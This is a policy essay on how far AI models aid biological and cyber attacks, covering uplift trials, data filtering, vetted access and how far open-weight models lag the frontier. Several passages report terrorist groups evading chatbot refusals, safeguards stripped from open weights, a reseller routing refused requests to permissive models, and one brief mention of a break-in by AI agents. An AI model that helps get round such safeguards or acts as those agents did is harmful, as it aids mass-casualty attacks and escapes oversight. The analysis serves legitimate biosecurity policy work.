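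The rate could also change quickly after a widely publicized successful attack. If each success inspires r new attempts on average, and each attempt succeeds with probability q, then each success leads to an average of rq further successes, those lead to (rq)² more, and so on. If rq is below 1, the total number of successful attacks is 1/(1 − rq) times the original number. If each success inspires five attempts and q is 10 per cent, imitation doubles the number of successful attacks. If q is 1 per cent, imitation adds only about 5 per cent.

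Past attacks fit this pattern. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Over the following 13 months, other attackers drove vehicles into crowds in Berlin, London, Stockholm and Barcelona. Lorries had been just as easy to obtain before Nice, so people had become more willing to use them. Aum's sarin attack also received enormous publicity, but no wave of nerve-gas attacks followed. The anthrax letters of 2001 led to thousands of hoaxes with harmless powder but hardly any attacks with real anthrax. Imitators copy the attacks they are able to carry out, so a model that raised q for a biological weapon could also raise m after the first success.

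### Armed groups that already use AI

The best evidence of terrorists using AI comes from northeast Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. The interviewees described both of the group's main factions using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to work on explosives, troubleshoot weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, came to the camps to train commanders and brought laptops. The factions set up specialist AI units that managed paid accounts. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and passed their questions to these units.

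Some of the former members said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, though everything they reported doing with AI was conventional. They also described larger explosions and better-coordinated attacks with fewer fighters. Juelich did not measure how much of this came from AI, and she does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. The accounts rely on the former members' memories.

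The Boko Haram case is a problem for defenders of managed access, because most of the tools were hosted services whose operators could have closed the accounts. When a model refused, trained users found ways around the refusal, asked their foreign trainers for help or changed accounts. Juelich did not test whether this would still work against the latest safeguards. Because the specialist units could use a single account to serve a whole armed faction, counting users as though each acted alone can understate how many people AI helps.

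Other extremists share what they learn about AI more informally. The German broadcaster DW reports that researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats (unrelated to the Chinese developer of Kimi), found extremists on Telegram exchanging prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers accounts the company closed between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The cell used Claude in place of software engineers, but it still had to build and test the hardware.

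The same publication describes the five biological cases behind the news reports that Claude had supported possible weapons development. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. One planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Another took about an hour to draft a complete grant application with Claude Opus 5 for research on how poxviruses evade the immune system. Two researchers worked on toxins that might become medicines or weapons. Volz called the cases "several potential plots" in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. That is stronger than anything Anthropic asserted, though Volz also reported that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

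How much AI helped varied from case to case. Anthropic's filters had limited the bird flu researcher to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that their help was mainly clerical. The filters hardly intervened in the toxin cases, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons rather than to stop experts working on new compounds. Bans had limited effect on a reseller that served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not operate. Its operator returned within days of being banned, and the platform used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

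We can learn little about the apocalyptic residual from these cases. Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state with such a programme can be deterred because it has territory and leaders to lose, so it belongs with Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerabilities rather than Type-1. It can still cause a disaster through an accident or an insider like Ivins.

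### The Llama-2 hackathon and its missing control

Early studies of q tested whether a chatbot would give dangerous information, which is easier than testing whether the information helps. In 2023 Gopal and colleagues invited 17 people to a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to pretend to be bioterrorists trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The organisers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to related strains, and they estimated a chance of about 95 per cent that it would fail to spread. Participants put the same openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama-2. The standard version nearly always refused, while the version with its safeguards removed nearly always tried to answer.

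In the study by Gopal and colleagues, no participant obtained all the necessary information in the one to three hours they had, although one came very close. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would give more people the ability to acquire biological weapons, no matter how good the original safeguards were.

That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. All the participants used the models, and no comparison group worked with the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues wrote that online resources and scientific papers already contained enough information to map out several feasible routes, so a participant who learned something from the unrestricted model might have found it with a search engine. The hackathon therefore measured the difference between a model that refuses and one that answers, not the uplift over the internet alone. It also ended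 before anyone had to do laboratory work.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, concluded that the available scientific evidence did not support the popular concerns, given what models could do at the time. It called for more rigorous studies, and two larger ones followed in February 2026.

### Novices and experts on virology tests

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, included a control group, which the hackathon lacked. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology difficult problems to solve on a computer. Some could use leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).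 Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the tests, and the novices with models beat the experts on three.

The comparison with experts makes the novices look better than they were, since experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Much of the evidence also comes from ten people, who answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. But the novices did not get the best performance out of the models, which often scored higher when they answered alone. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

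One of the tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for practical help with problems in virology laboratories. Earlier work by SecureBio, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that the leading model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on it, even on questions from their own specialities. Experts had expected such hands-on knowledge to be hard to find in books and therefore hard for a model to learn. The result removed this common reason for doubting that AI could help an attacker.

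A high score still doesn't show that a novice can do the work. A beginner may follow a wrong suggestion and lose a week, while a virologist may recognise the mistake and ask a better question. Finding out how much this matters required testing novices in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized controlled trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

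The participants then spent 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. They worked independently on five tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

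Hong and colleagues chose their main measure in advance: the share of participants who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without AI. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

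So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could not estimate the models' effect precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

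Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. The AI models seem to have helped people start and get further, but often gave wrong answers on a task that involved genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

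Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain on a computer, but the trial suggests that most of that benefit was lost in laboratory work. How much the remaining 1.4-fold gain matters depends on the starting value of q. If an attacker's chance rises from 0.01 to 0.014 per cent, almost nothing changes. If it rises from 6.6 to about 9.4 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten attackers succeeds rises from about 49 to 63 per cent. A small gain could also compound over a long project, since five independent steps, each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, would together be more than five times as likely to succeed. However, Hong and colleagues saw no sign of this. They estimated a 1.32-fold gain for completing the three core tasks together, slightly lower than for a single typical task.

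The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best public evidence on q, but it settles little about the models of 2026. The participants had Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 for most of the summer, and GPT-5 in the last weeks. Developers have since released several more generations, and if the best open models are only about six months behind the closed ones, anyone can now download a model at least as good as those the participants used. People also have more practice using AI. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case, since better interfaces or laboratory automation could make the same models more useful.

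Other features of the trial make an attack look easier than it would be. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, buy materials without raising suspicion, hide their work, or carry one product through every stage. The 6.6 per cent who completed the core tasks without AI were therefore nowhere near having a weapon, and the figure is not an estimate of q.

Repeating the trial with current models would answer some of these questions, but no experiment could measure q directly. That would require someone to build a weapon, as Steph Guerra of RAND told The Irish Times.

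### What developers and forecasters conclude

Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as moderately funded teams with expert members, to create new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

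Treating a model as having reached a threshold is a precaution and does not mean that anybody has demonstrated the ability. Anthropic describes its decision to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 this way. Hong and colleagues later gave novices the same model and found no clear effect on whether they finished, so the precaution may have come early. The evidence for CB-2 is weaker still, but Anthropic has become less confident in ruling it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. In September, Anthropic wrote that it could no longer give the assurance it had given for its 2025 models, that they were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user.

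The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with unusually good forecasting records for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked them how likely humans are to cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

| Situation | Median specialist's estimate of the yearly probability |
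|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI gains specified biological abilities, such as matching a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI gains those abilities, but models have strong safeguards and suppliers must screen orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

By these estimates, AI would multiply the risk by five, and safeguards would remove most of the increase. Publishing a model's weights would undermine the safeguards on it, but not the screening of DNA orders. The 1.2-percentage-point increase in risk from AI would match Greenblatt's estimate if about one in ten of the additional epidemics were on the scale of COVID-19.

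Most of the specialists expected AI to match top virologists on the test only after 2030, but SecureBio's results suggested that a model had done so by the spring of 2025. Taken literally, the survey implies that the yearly risk is already 1.5 per cent, unless safeguards have reduced it. But the specialists may have chosen that figure because they thought only a very powerful AI could pass such a test. Novices with similar models still struggle in the laboratory, so passing the test seems to be a weaker sign of danger than the specialists assumed.

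Experts have underestimated how fast models would improve on written tests, but overestimated how much novices would achieve with them. A group of specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12 per cent of participants in the trial would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it, and both figures were far too high. Experts also disagree about the baseline. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses older forecasts about genetically engineered pandemics to derive baseline rates of 0.04 per cent for superforecasters and 0.18 per cent for domain experts. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists had not reached a consensus on the level of risk.

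### Who can run a frontier open model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but not everyone can run one. The framework by Tse and colleagues distinguishes four kinds of people who might misuse published weights:

| Actor | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run a model with existing software and rely on publicly shared ways around its refusals |
| Skilled developers | Adjust or edit a model on a single machine with public tools |
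| Professional teams | Fully retrain a model and build agents or other systems around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of an AI developer |

Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models mainly help well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes so much computing power and skill. This is true of people who do everything themselves. In 2023 Gopal and colleagues estimated that renting a server with eight processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, cost about 15 to 25 dollars an hour. At those prices, a model that needs a terabyte of memory would require two such servers and cost 30 to 50 dollars an hour, or 3,000 to 5,000 dollars for a hundred hours. The larger gpt-oss model needs only one of these processors, which would cost about two or three dollars an hour.

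A computing cost of a few thousand dollars puts off people who are merely curious, but Aum could easily have paid it, and so could many individuals. An attacker willing to spend a year on a weapon will also have to pay for a laboratory and supplies. If the cost of computing discourages harmless users far more than attackers, it lowers N and raises m, and the number of attackers, Nm, hardly falls.

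Many people don't need to rent a server, because companies host popular open models and charge a small amount for each request. The host can monitor its customers and cut them off, which restores some of the control that the developer gave up by publishing the weights. But an attacker can look for the least careful host, and the reseller Anthropic described had automated the search for a more permissive model.

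Skill is an even weaker barrier than money, because once one skilled person removes a model's safeguards, others can download the result. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions that no longer refuse requests. N therefore depends more on how long a model's safeguards last against a professional team than on how many people could defeat them.

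The cost of a given level of ability also tends to fall as developers improve smaller models. In a year or two, a single processor may be able to run a model as capable as one that only companies can run today. If a decision is irreversible, N should include people who will be able to run the model later as well as those who can run it now.

The profiling taxonomy distinguishes attackers by six attributes: money, technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure and how long they can keep going. A lone student and a sect with a laboratory could therefore have very different chances of success with the same copy of a model. The ten attackers in the earlier examples all had the same q, but in reality one well-organised group might account for most of the risk.

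### Known agents and new ones

The distinction between CB-1 and CB-2 matters because known agents probably cannot cause devastation in Bostrom's sense. His threshold is about 1.2 billion deaths at today's population, about 40 times the 30 million that Greenblatt attributes to COVID-19. The 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, but its descendants still circulate and have left much of the population with some immunity. Gopal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the scientific literature did not yet describe any virus, except smallpox, that was particularly likely to cause a new pandemic if released. They considered smallpox largely out of reach for anyone but a state.

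AI help with known agents could still lead to terrible attacks, but it would create a Type-1 vulnerability only if a great many attackers succeeded. A new agent might be far worse, because nobody would be immune to it and there might be no vaccine or treatment. To do that much harm, it would also have to spread from person to person. The researchers in Anthropic's toxin cases were working on new compounds, but a toxin does not spread this way, so it harms only the people it reaches directly.

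Designing a new agent that combines these properties is much harder than copying an old one. A model could propose changes to a virus, but somebody would have to test them, which might take animal experiments and a specialised laboratory. For now, that restricts N to experts and states, few of whom belong to the apocalyptic residual. Nobody has run a trial like Hong and colleagues' for new agents. Guerra explains that studying whether AI can help somebody build a novel influenza virus is often neither possible nor advisable, because success would be dangerous. Tests of CB-2 therefore have to rely on computer exercises and expert judgement, which provide weaker evidence than the laboratory trial does for known agents.

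The two kinds of help could also work together. Suppose that a state programme or an academic laboratory, with or without AI, designs a far more dangerous virus and the design becomes public. The virus would then be a known agent, and a model with only CB-1 abilities might help a novice make it. The number of people able to cause devastation could jump from a few expert teams to everyone who can run such a model and work in a laboratory. A company could tighten the filters on a hosted model the day the design appeared, but it could do nothing about a model whose weights it had published years earlier, before the design existed.

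## Releasing a model without its dangerous capabilities

If a developer could remove a model's dangerous ability and publish the rest, it would not have to choose between open release and restriction. The public would get most of what open weights offer, and the apocalyptic residual would gain little. But people who download a model can change it, so the removal has to withstand their attempts to restore the ability.

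Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them, so anyone with the weights can train it to answer again. RAND researchers who tested a few open-weight models in 2026 found this trivial and cheap. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which aims to erase selected knowledge from a finished model, but Tse and colleagues write that it tends to hide the knowledge and leave it recoverable. Guerra is unsure whether anyone will ever build safeguards that withstand tampering.

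### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Data filtering removes documents about dangerous subjects from that collection before training starts. The developer first decides what the model should not learn, such as the parts of virology most useful for making weapons. A quick check, such as a search for technical terms, picks out documents that may cover the subject. A classifier, a small model trained to sort text, then examines those more carefully. The developer deletes the documents the classifier flags and trains the model from scratch on the rest.

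To restore an ability that a developer has only suppressed, an attacker needs to change how the model uses information it already contains. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to train the model on it, which takes suitable texts, more computing power, and enough expertise to tell whether the training worked.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained several from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and tested each on questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Filtering greatly lowered the scores. To simulate an attack, they then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text related to biological threats, roughly the length of two thousand books. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as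 much of this training as models whose protections were added after pretraining, and filtering did not worsen performance on unrelated tasks.

Casper and colleagues report that the filter took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, but also threw out many harmless documents. To see why, suppose a collection has a billion documents, one in 10,000 of them hazardous. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the hazardous documents and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the others will miss 1,000 hazardous documents and delete 99,000, along with about ten million harmless ones. Those harmless documents are only 1 per cent of the collection, but most would probably be about biology and medicine.

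Nobody knows how many hazardous documents a model can be trained on before it learns the subject. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. The largest open models have over a hundred times as many parameters as those in the experiments. A model might also infer dangerous knowledge from individually harmless documents. If the filter fails, the developer may find out only at the end of a long and expensive training run, and then have to start again.

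Results outside these experiments are mixed. Filtering seems to work best on whole scientific fields and less well on narrow topics or simple tendencies such as offensive language. Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective, but developers disclose too little about what they remove for anyone to explain why. In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also judge filtering more robust than unlearning. But Stephen Casper co-wrote the update, the survey of open problems and the paper on the original experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

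O'Brien and colleagues also found an important limit to filtering, which is that the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt. An attacker can supply it by connecting a downloaded model to a search engine, since the filter doesn't affect what the model reads after training. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a web browser in their worst-case biology tests, and a realistic test of a filtered model would have to include one too.

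Filtering therefore works best when the dangerous knowledge is hard to find, or when a novice would not recognise it as relevant. It offers less protection when the facts are already online, as Gopal and colleagues believed they were for the 1918 influenza virus. Even then, a filtered model might give worse advice about failed experiments than an unfiltered one, if good advice depends on having learned from thousands of papers and not just on looking up the right one. A laboratory trial could measure the difference by giving some novices a filtered model, others an unfiltered one, and all of them web access.

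### Evo 2 and biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, instead of ordinary text. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Other tools propose new sequences that might, for example, bind to a tumour cell. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast with Guerra, describes an experiment in which scientists used AI models to design entirely new viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, and doctors might one day use such viruses to treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The worry is that similar tools could help an expert design a virus to which no human is immune. Such a virus might cross Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

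Evo 2's developers tried to keep dangerous capabilities out of the model by filtering its training data. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, published the model's weights, code and training data in February 2025. Evo 2 was trained to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, using about nine trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other forms of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi, but kept those that infect bacteria. In their own tests, the model performed poorly on the excluded viruses.

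In later, less reassuring tests, other researchers found that further training could sometimes quickly restore excluded knowledge. They also found that biological models may contain signals relevant to misuse even when their developers have filtered the data.

Two features of biology may explain why excluding data seems to work less well here than in the experiments with language models, though neither explanation has been established. First, viral genomes are short compared with the text a language model needs to learn a subject, and public databases contain many of them, so the excluded data is small and easy to find. Second, living things share many biological mechanisms. About 8 per cent of the human genome consists of the remains of ancient viruses, and viruses depend on the cells they infect, so a model might learn something about animal viruses from the genomes its developers kept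 in the training data.

The exclusion also makes the model less useful to researchers working on vaccines and antiviral drugs, who are often the people who most need a model that understands human viruses.

Filtering would remain effective for longer if attackers could not easily get the excluded data. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says that drug companies already restrict access to much of their data and many of their tools, and that she worries more about open data and tools, including those from universities. Controlling access to the most sensitive new datasets could therefore support a filter, but it would not help with genomes that are already public.

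Developers also have to consider how models work together. Lee, Worland and colleagues found that language-model agents can carry out the first steps of using biological tools (*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, 2026). This could reduce the expertise a person needs to use them. A language model with little knowledge of viruses might still operate a design tool with much more, so someone who tested each separately could underestimate what they can do together.

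Tests cannot fully establish that a model lacks an ability, because they cover only the tasks and attacks that somebody thought to include. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, recommends testing biological models before release, including after hostile retraining. It also discusses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a company prove a private model's test result without revealing the model's weights. Such a proof would confirm the result, but the model could still have hazardous abilities that the test missed.

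### Hacking skills and ordinary programming

Most users of a general AI model would never miss advanced virology, but they would notice if the model could not program. Bengio and colleagues give coding as an example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because the skills that make a model valuable to programmers can also help it attack computer systems.

Useful and dangerous abilities also overlap in security work. To repair a flaw, a programmer first has to find it, and often has to show that an attacker could exploit it before anyone treats the repair as urgent. An attacker does the same work for a different purpose. A developer could remove some malicious software from the training data, but a model that understands programs well enough to repair them may be able to work out much of what is missing. Casper and colleagues list closely connected abilities like these among the unsolved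 problems of data filtering.

A model's dangerous capabilities can also grow faster than its developer expects. According to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from training after pretraining. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting real software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On another test with 869 tasks and a six-hour limit, it completed 130 tasks, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. Z.AI writes that these abilities "developed faster than we expected", although it had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by practising in controlled environments.

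The improvement came from practice after pretraining, so filtering the pretraining text could not have prevented it. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another group with enough skill and computing power could try to train the model in the same way. A developer therefore has to consider the cyber-offence capabilities that others could add to a published model through further training, as well as those it has at release.

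A more selective method would train a model so that particular abilities sit in separate modules, which the developer could leave out of the published version. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have shown this only at small scale. The method would probably suit specialised biological knowledge better than hacking, because leaving out a module for finding security flaws would also remove much of what an honest programmer needs.

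### Vetted users and two versions of a model

When a developer cannot remove a dangerous ability without ruining the model, it can limit who uses that ability. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents perform biological tasks, suggests leaving highly dual-use abilities out of widely available models, especially open-weight ones, while letting accredited researchers use those abilities after identity checks. Under its recommendations, no model should help anyone evade the screening of DNA orders, but access to help with designing DNA fragments or running laboratory robots could vary by user group.

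A developer could follow this advice by publishing a filtered model and offering the complete version as a hosted service. A student could study or adapt the filtered model, and a vaccine researcher could apply to use the complete one. This would keep most of the benefits of open release, including the protection against losing access to everything at once, and would restrict only the capabilities that raise concerns about mass killing.

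According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though, attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. They could practise on the public version without being monitored, then try the same attacks on the hosted one. The developer would also have to pay for two models, since it has to train the filtered version from scratch.

Guerra expects managed access to stop only some attackers. She says safeguards on a model might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. RAND (2026) accordingly treats access controls as one part of a nine-measure strategy. Three of the nine restrict dangerous information and AI tools, and RAND warns that several would lose their effect if the United States adopted them alone.

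### Defenders first

In cybersecurity, vetted access can also give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model to find and repair flaws before attackers get it. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while its security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers, who could then benefit from the model without having a copy.

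eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. By Z.AI's own count, more than 1,000 were of high or critical severity. The article also quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay in releasing weights on safety grounds. His organisation later wrote its risk framework together with Z.AI, so he is not a distant observer, but a public precedent could still make it easier for other Chinese developers to wait.

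Two weeks is a short time to repair so much software. If maintainers fixed half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, about 72 per cent would still be open after two weeks and 12.5 per cent after 90 days, a common deadline for keeping a newly reported flaw confidential. Many users also install repairs late or never. The two-week delay would have helped most with the worst flaws, if maintainers fixed those first.

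*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary limits on access with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. eWeek reports that Z.AI reserved sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, but Z.AI could enforce this restriction only until it published the weights. The model's Hugging Face page has since recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month and links to 37 compressed versions, which need less memory to run.

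Z.AI's approach makes more sense for software than for biology. A software company can distribute a patch within days, but no country can develop a vaccine and protect its population in two weeks. A developer that gave defenders first access to a model able to help make a biological weapon might have to wait years before it could safely publish the weights, or might never be able to.

### Who vets the users, and who hears appeals

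A developer that vets users itself knows its model well and can act quickly, but it has commercial reasons to favour large customers and turn away competitors. Governments can check criminal records and intelligence that companies cannot see, but they may refuse people for political reasons. Tse and colleagues expect hosting platforms to do more of the identity checks for open-weight models. Each arrangement creates a gatekeeper with the powers that supporters of open release fear.

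Dividing these decisions between different bodies could limit those powers. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that public AI safety institutes lead the development of risk thresholds and documented testing methods. An institute could decide which capabilities need restricted access, while another body decides who gets it. The company would then have less freedom to call a model dangerous just to keep charging for it, and the institute could not use access to reward or punish particular customers.

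Guerra points to the existing controls on human genome data as a precedent for decisions about individual users. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health review requests for such data, and the researcher's institution has to support the application. Universities know more about their staff than an AI company does, and they have something to lose if a researcher breaks the rules. But a scheme that relies on them would disadvantage independent researchers, small companies and scientists whose institutions are little known abroad. It would also fail to stop someone like Bruce Ivins, who worked inside a trusted laboratory.

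Vetting needs an appeal procedure because almost everyone it refuses will be harmless. Suppose 10,000 legitimate users and ten attackers apply, and the operator refuses 5 per cent of the legitimate users and 90 per cent of the attackers. It will turn away 500 legitimate users and nine attackers, so more than 98 per cent of those refused will be legitimate. If an appeal body admits 400 of the 500 but also mistakenly admits one attacker, two attackers will have access instead of one. If each has a 10 per cent chance of success, the risk of a successful attack rises from 10 to 19 per cent. Whether admitting 400 more legitimate users justifies that increase depends on how many people an attack would kill, so a model that can help find software flaws could have a more generous appeal procedure than one that can help design a virus.

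Existing rules for dangerous pathogens show that strict vetting and appeals can coexist. In the United States, people who want to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must pass an FBI security assessment, and those who fail can appeal in writing to the government department in charge. An AI scheme could similarly send appeals to a body independent of whoever made the first decision. The operator would have to give rejected applicants a reason, but a very detailed one might teach an attacker how to pass next time, so the operator could tell the independent body more than it tells the applicant.

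Some people cannot wait for a written appeal. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after closed models had refused to help. A managed service could give known defenders emergency access for a few days, record everything they did and review it afterwards. Defenders would have to register before an attack, and the operator would need staff on call at all hours.

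## How long restriction lasts and whether defences catch up

Restricting access to a dangerous model protects people only until another developer publishes an equally capable one. How much the restriction helps depends on how long that takes and whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

### How far open models lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Epoch had previously found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

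The four-month estimate may be too low. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up even if it scores slightly lower than the closed model, as long as the difference could be due to chance. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The gap in scores between open and closed models averaged 8 points, about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch adds that companies do not always release their best closed models, and that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more aggressively for public ones.

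The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for a data analyst to problems for people with more than ten years' experience. It also tested the models on simulated company networks, including one where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Two open models released in 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

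Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several later measurements, including one of hacking with the newer GLM-5.3.

| Test | Source | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
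| Simulated attack on a company network | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Combined hacking score, October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open models | About 7 months |

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results, and says the results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that prompted the July 2026 letter on open weights, did not match the leading closed models when it appeared. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and, according to The Decoder, found that it did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.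 Its safeguards blocked none of the offensive work.

There is less evidence about biology. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on both hacking and biology and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, however, called GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true, because closed models improved so fast in early 2026 that a lag of a few months meant a large gap in capability.

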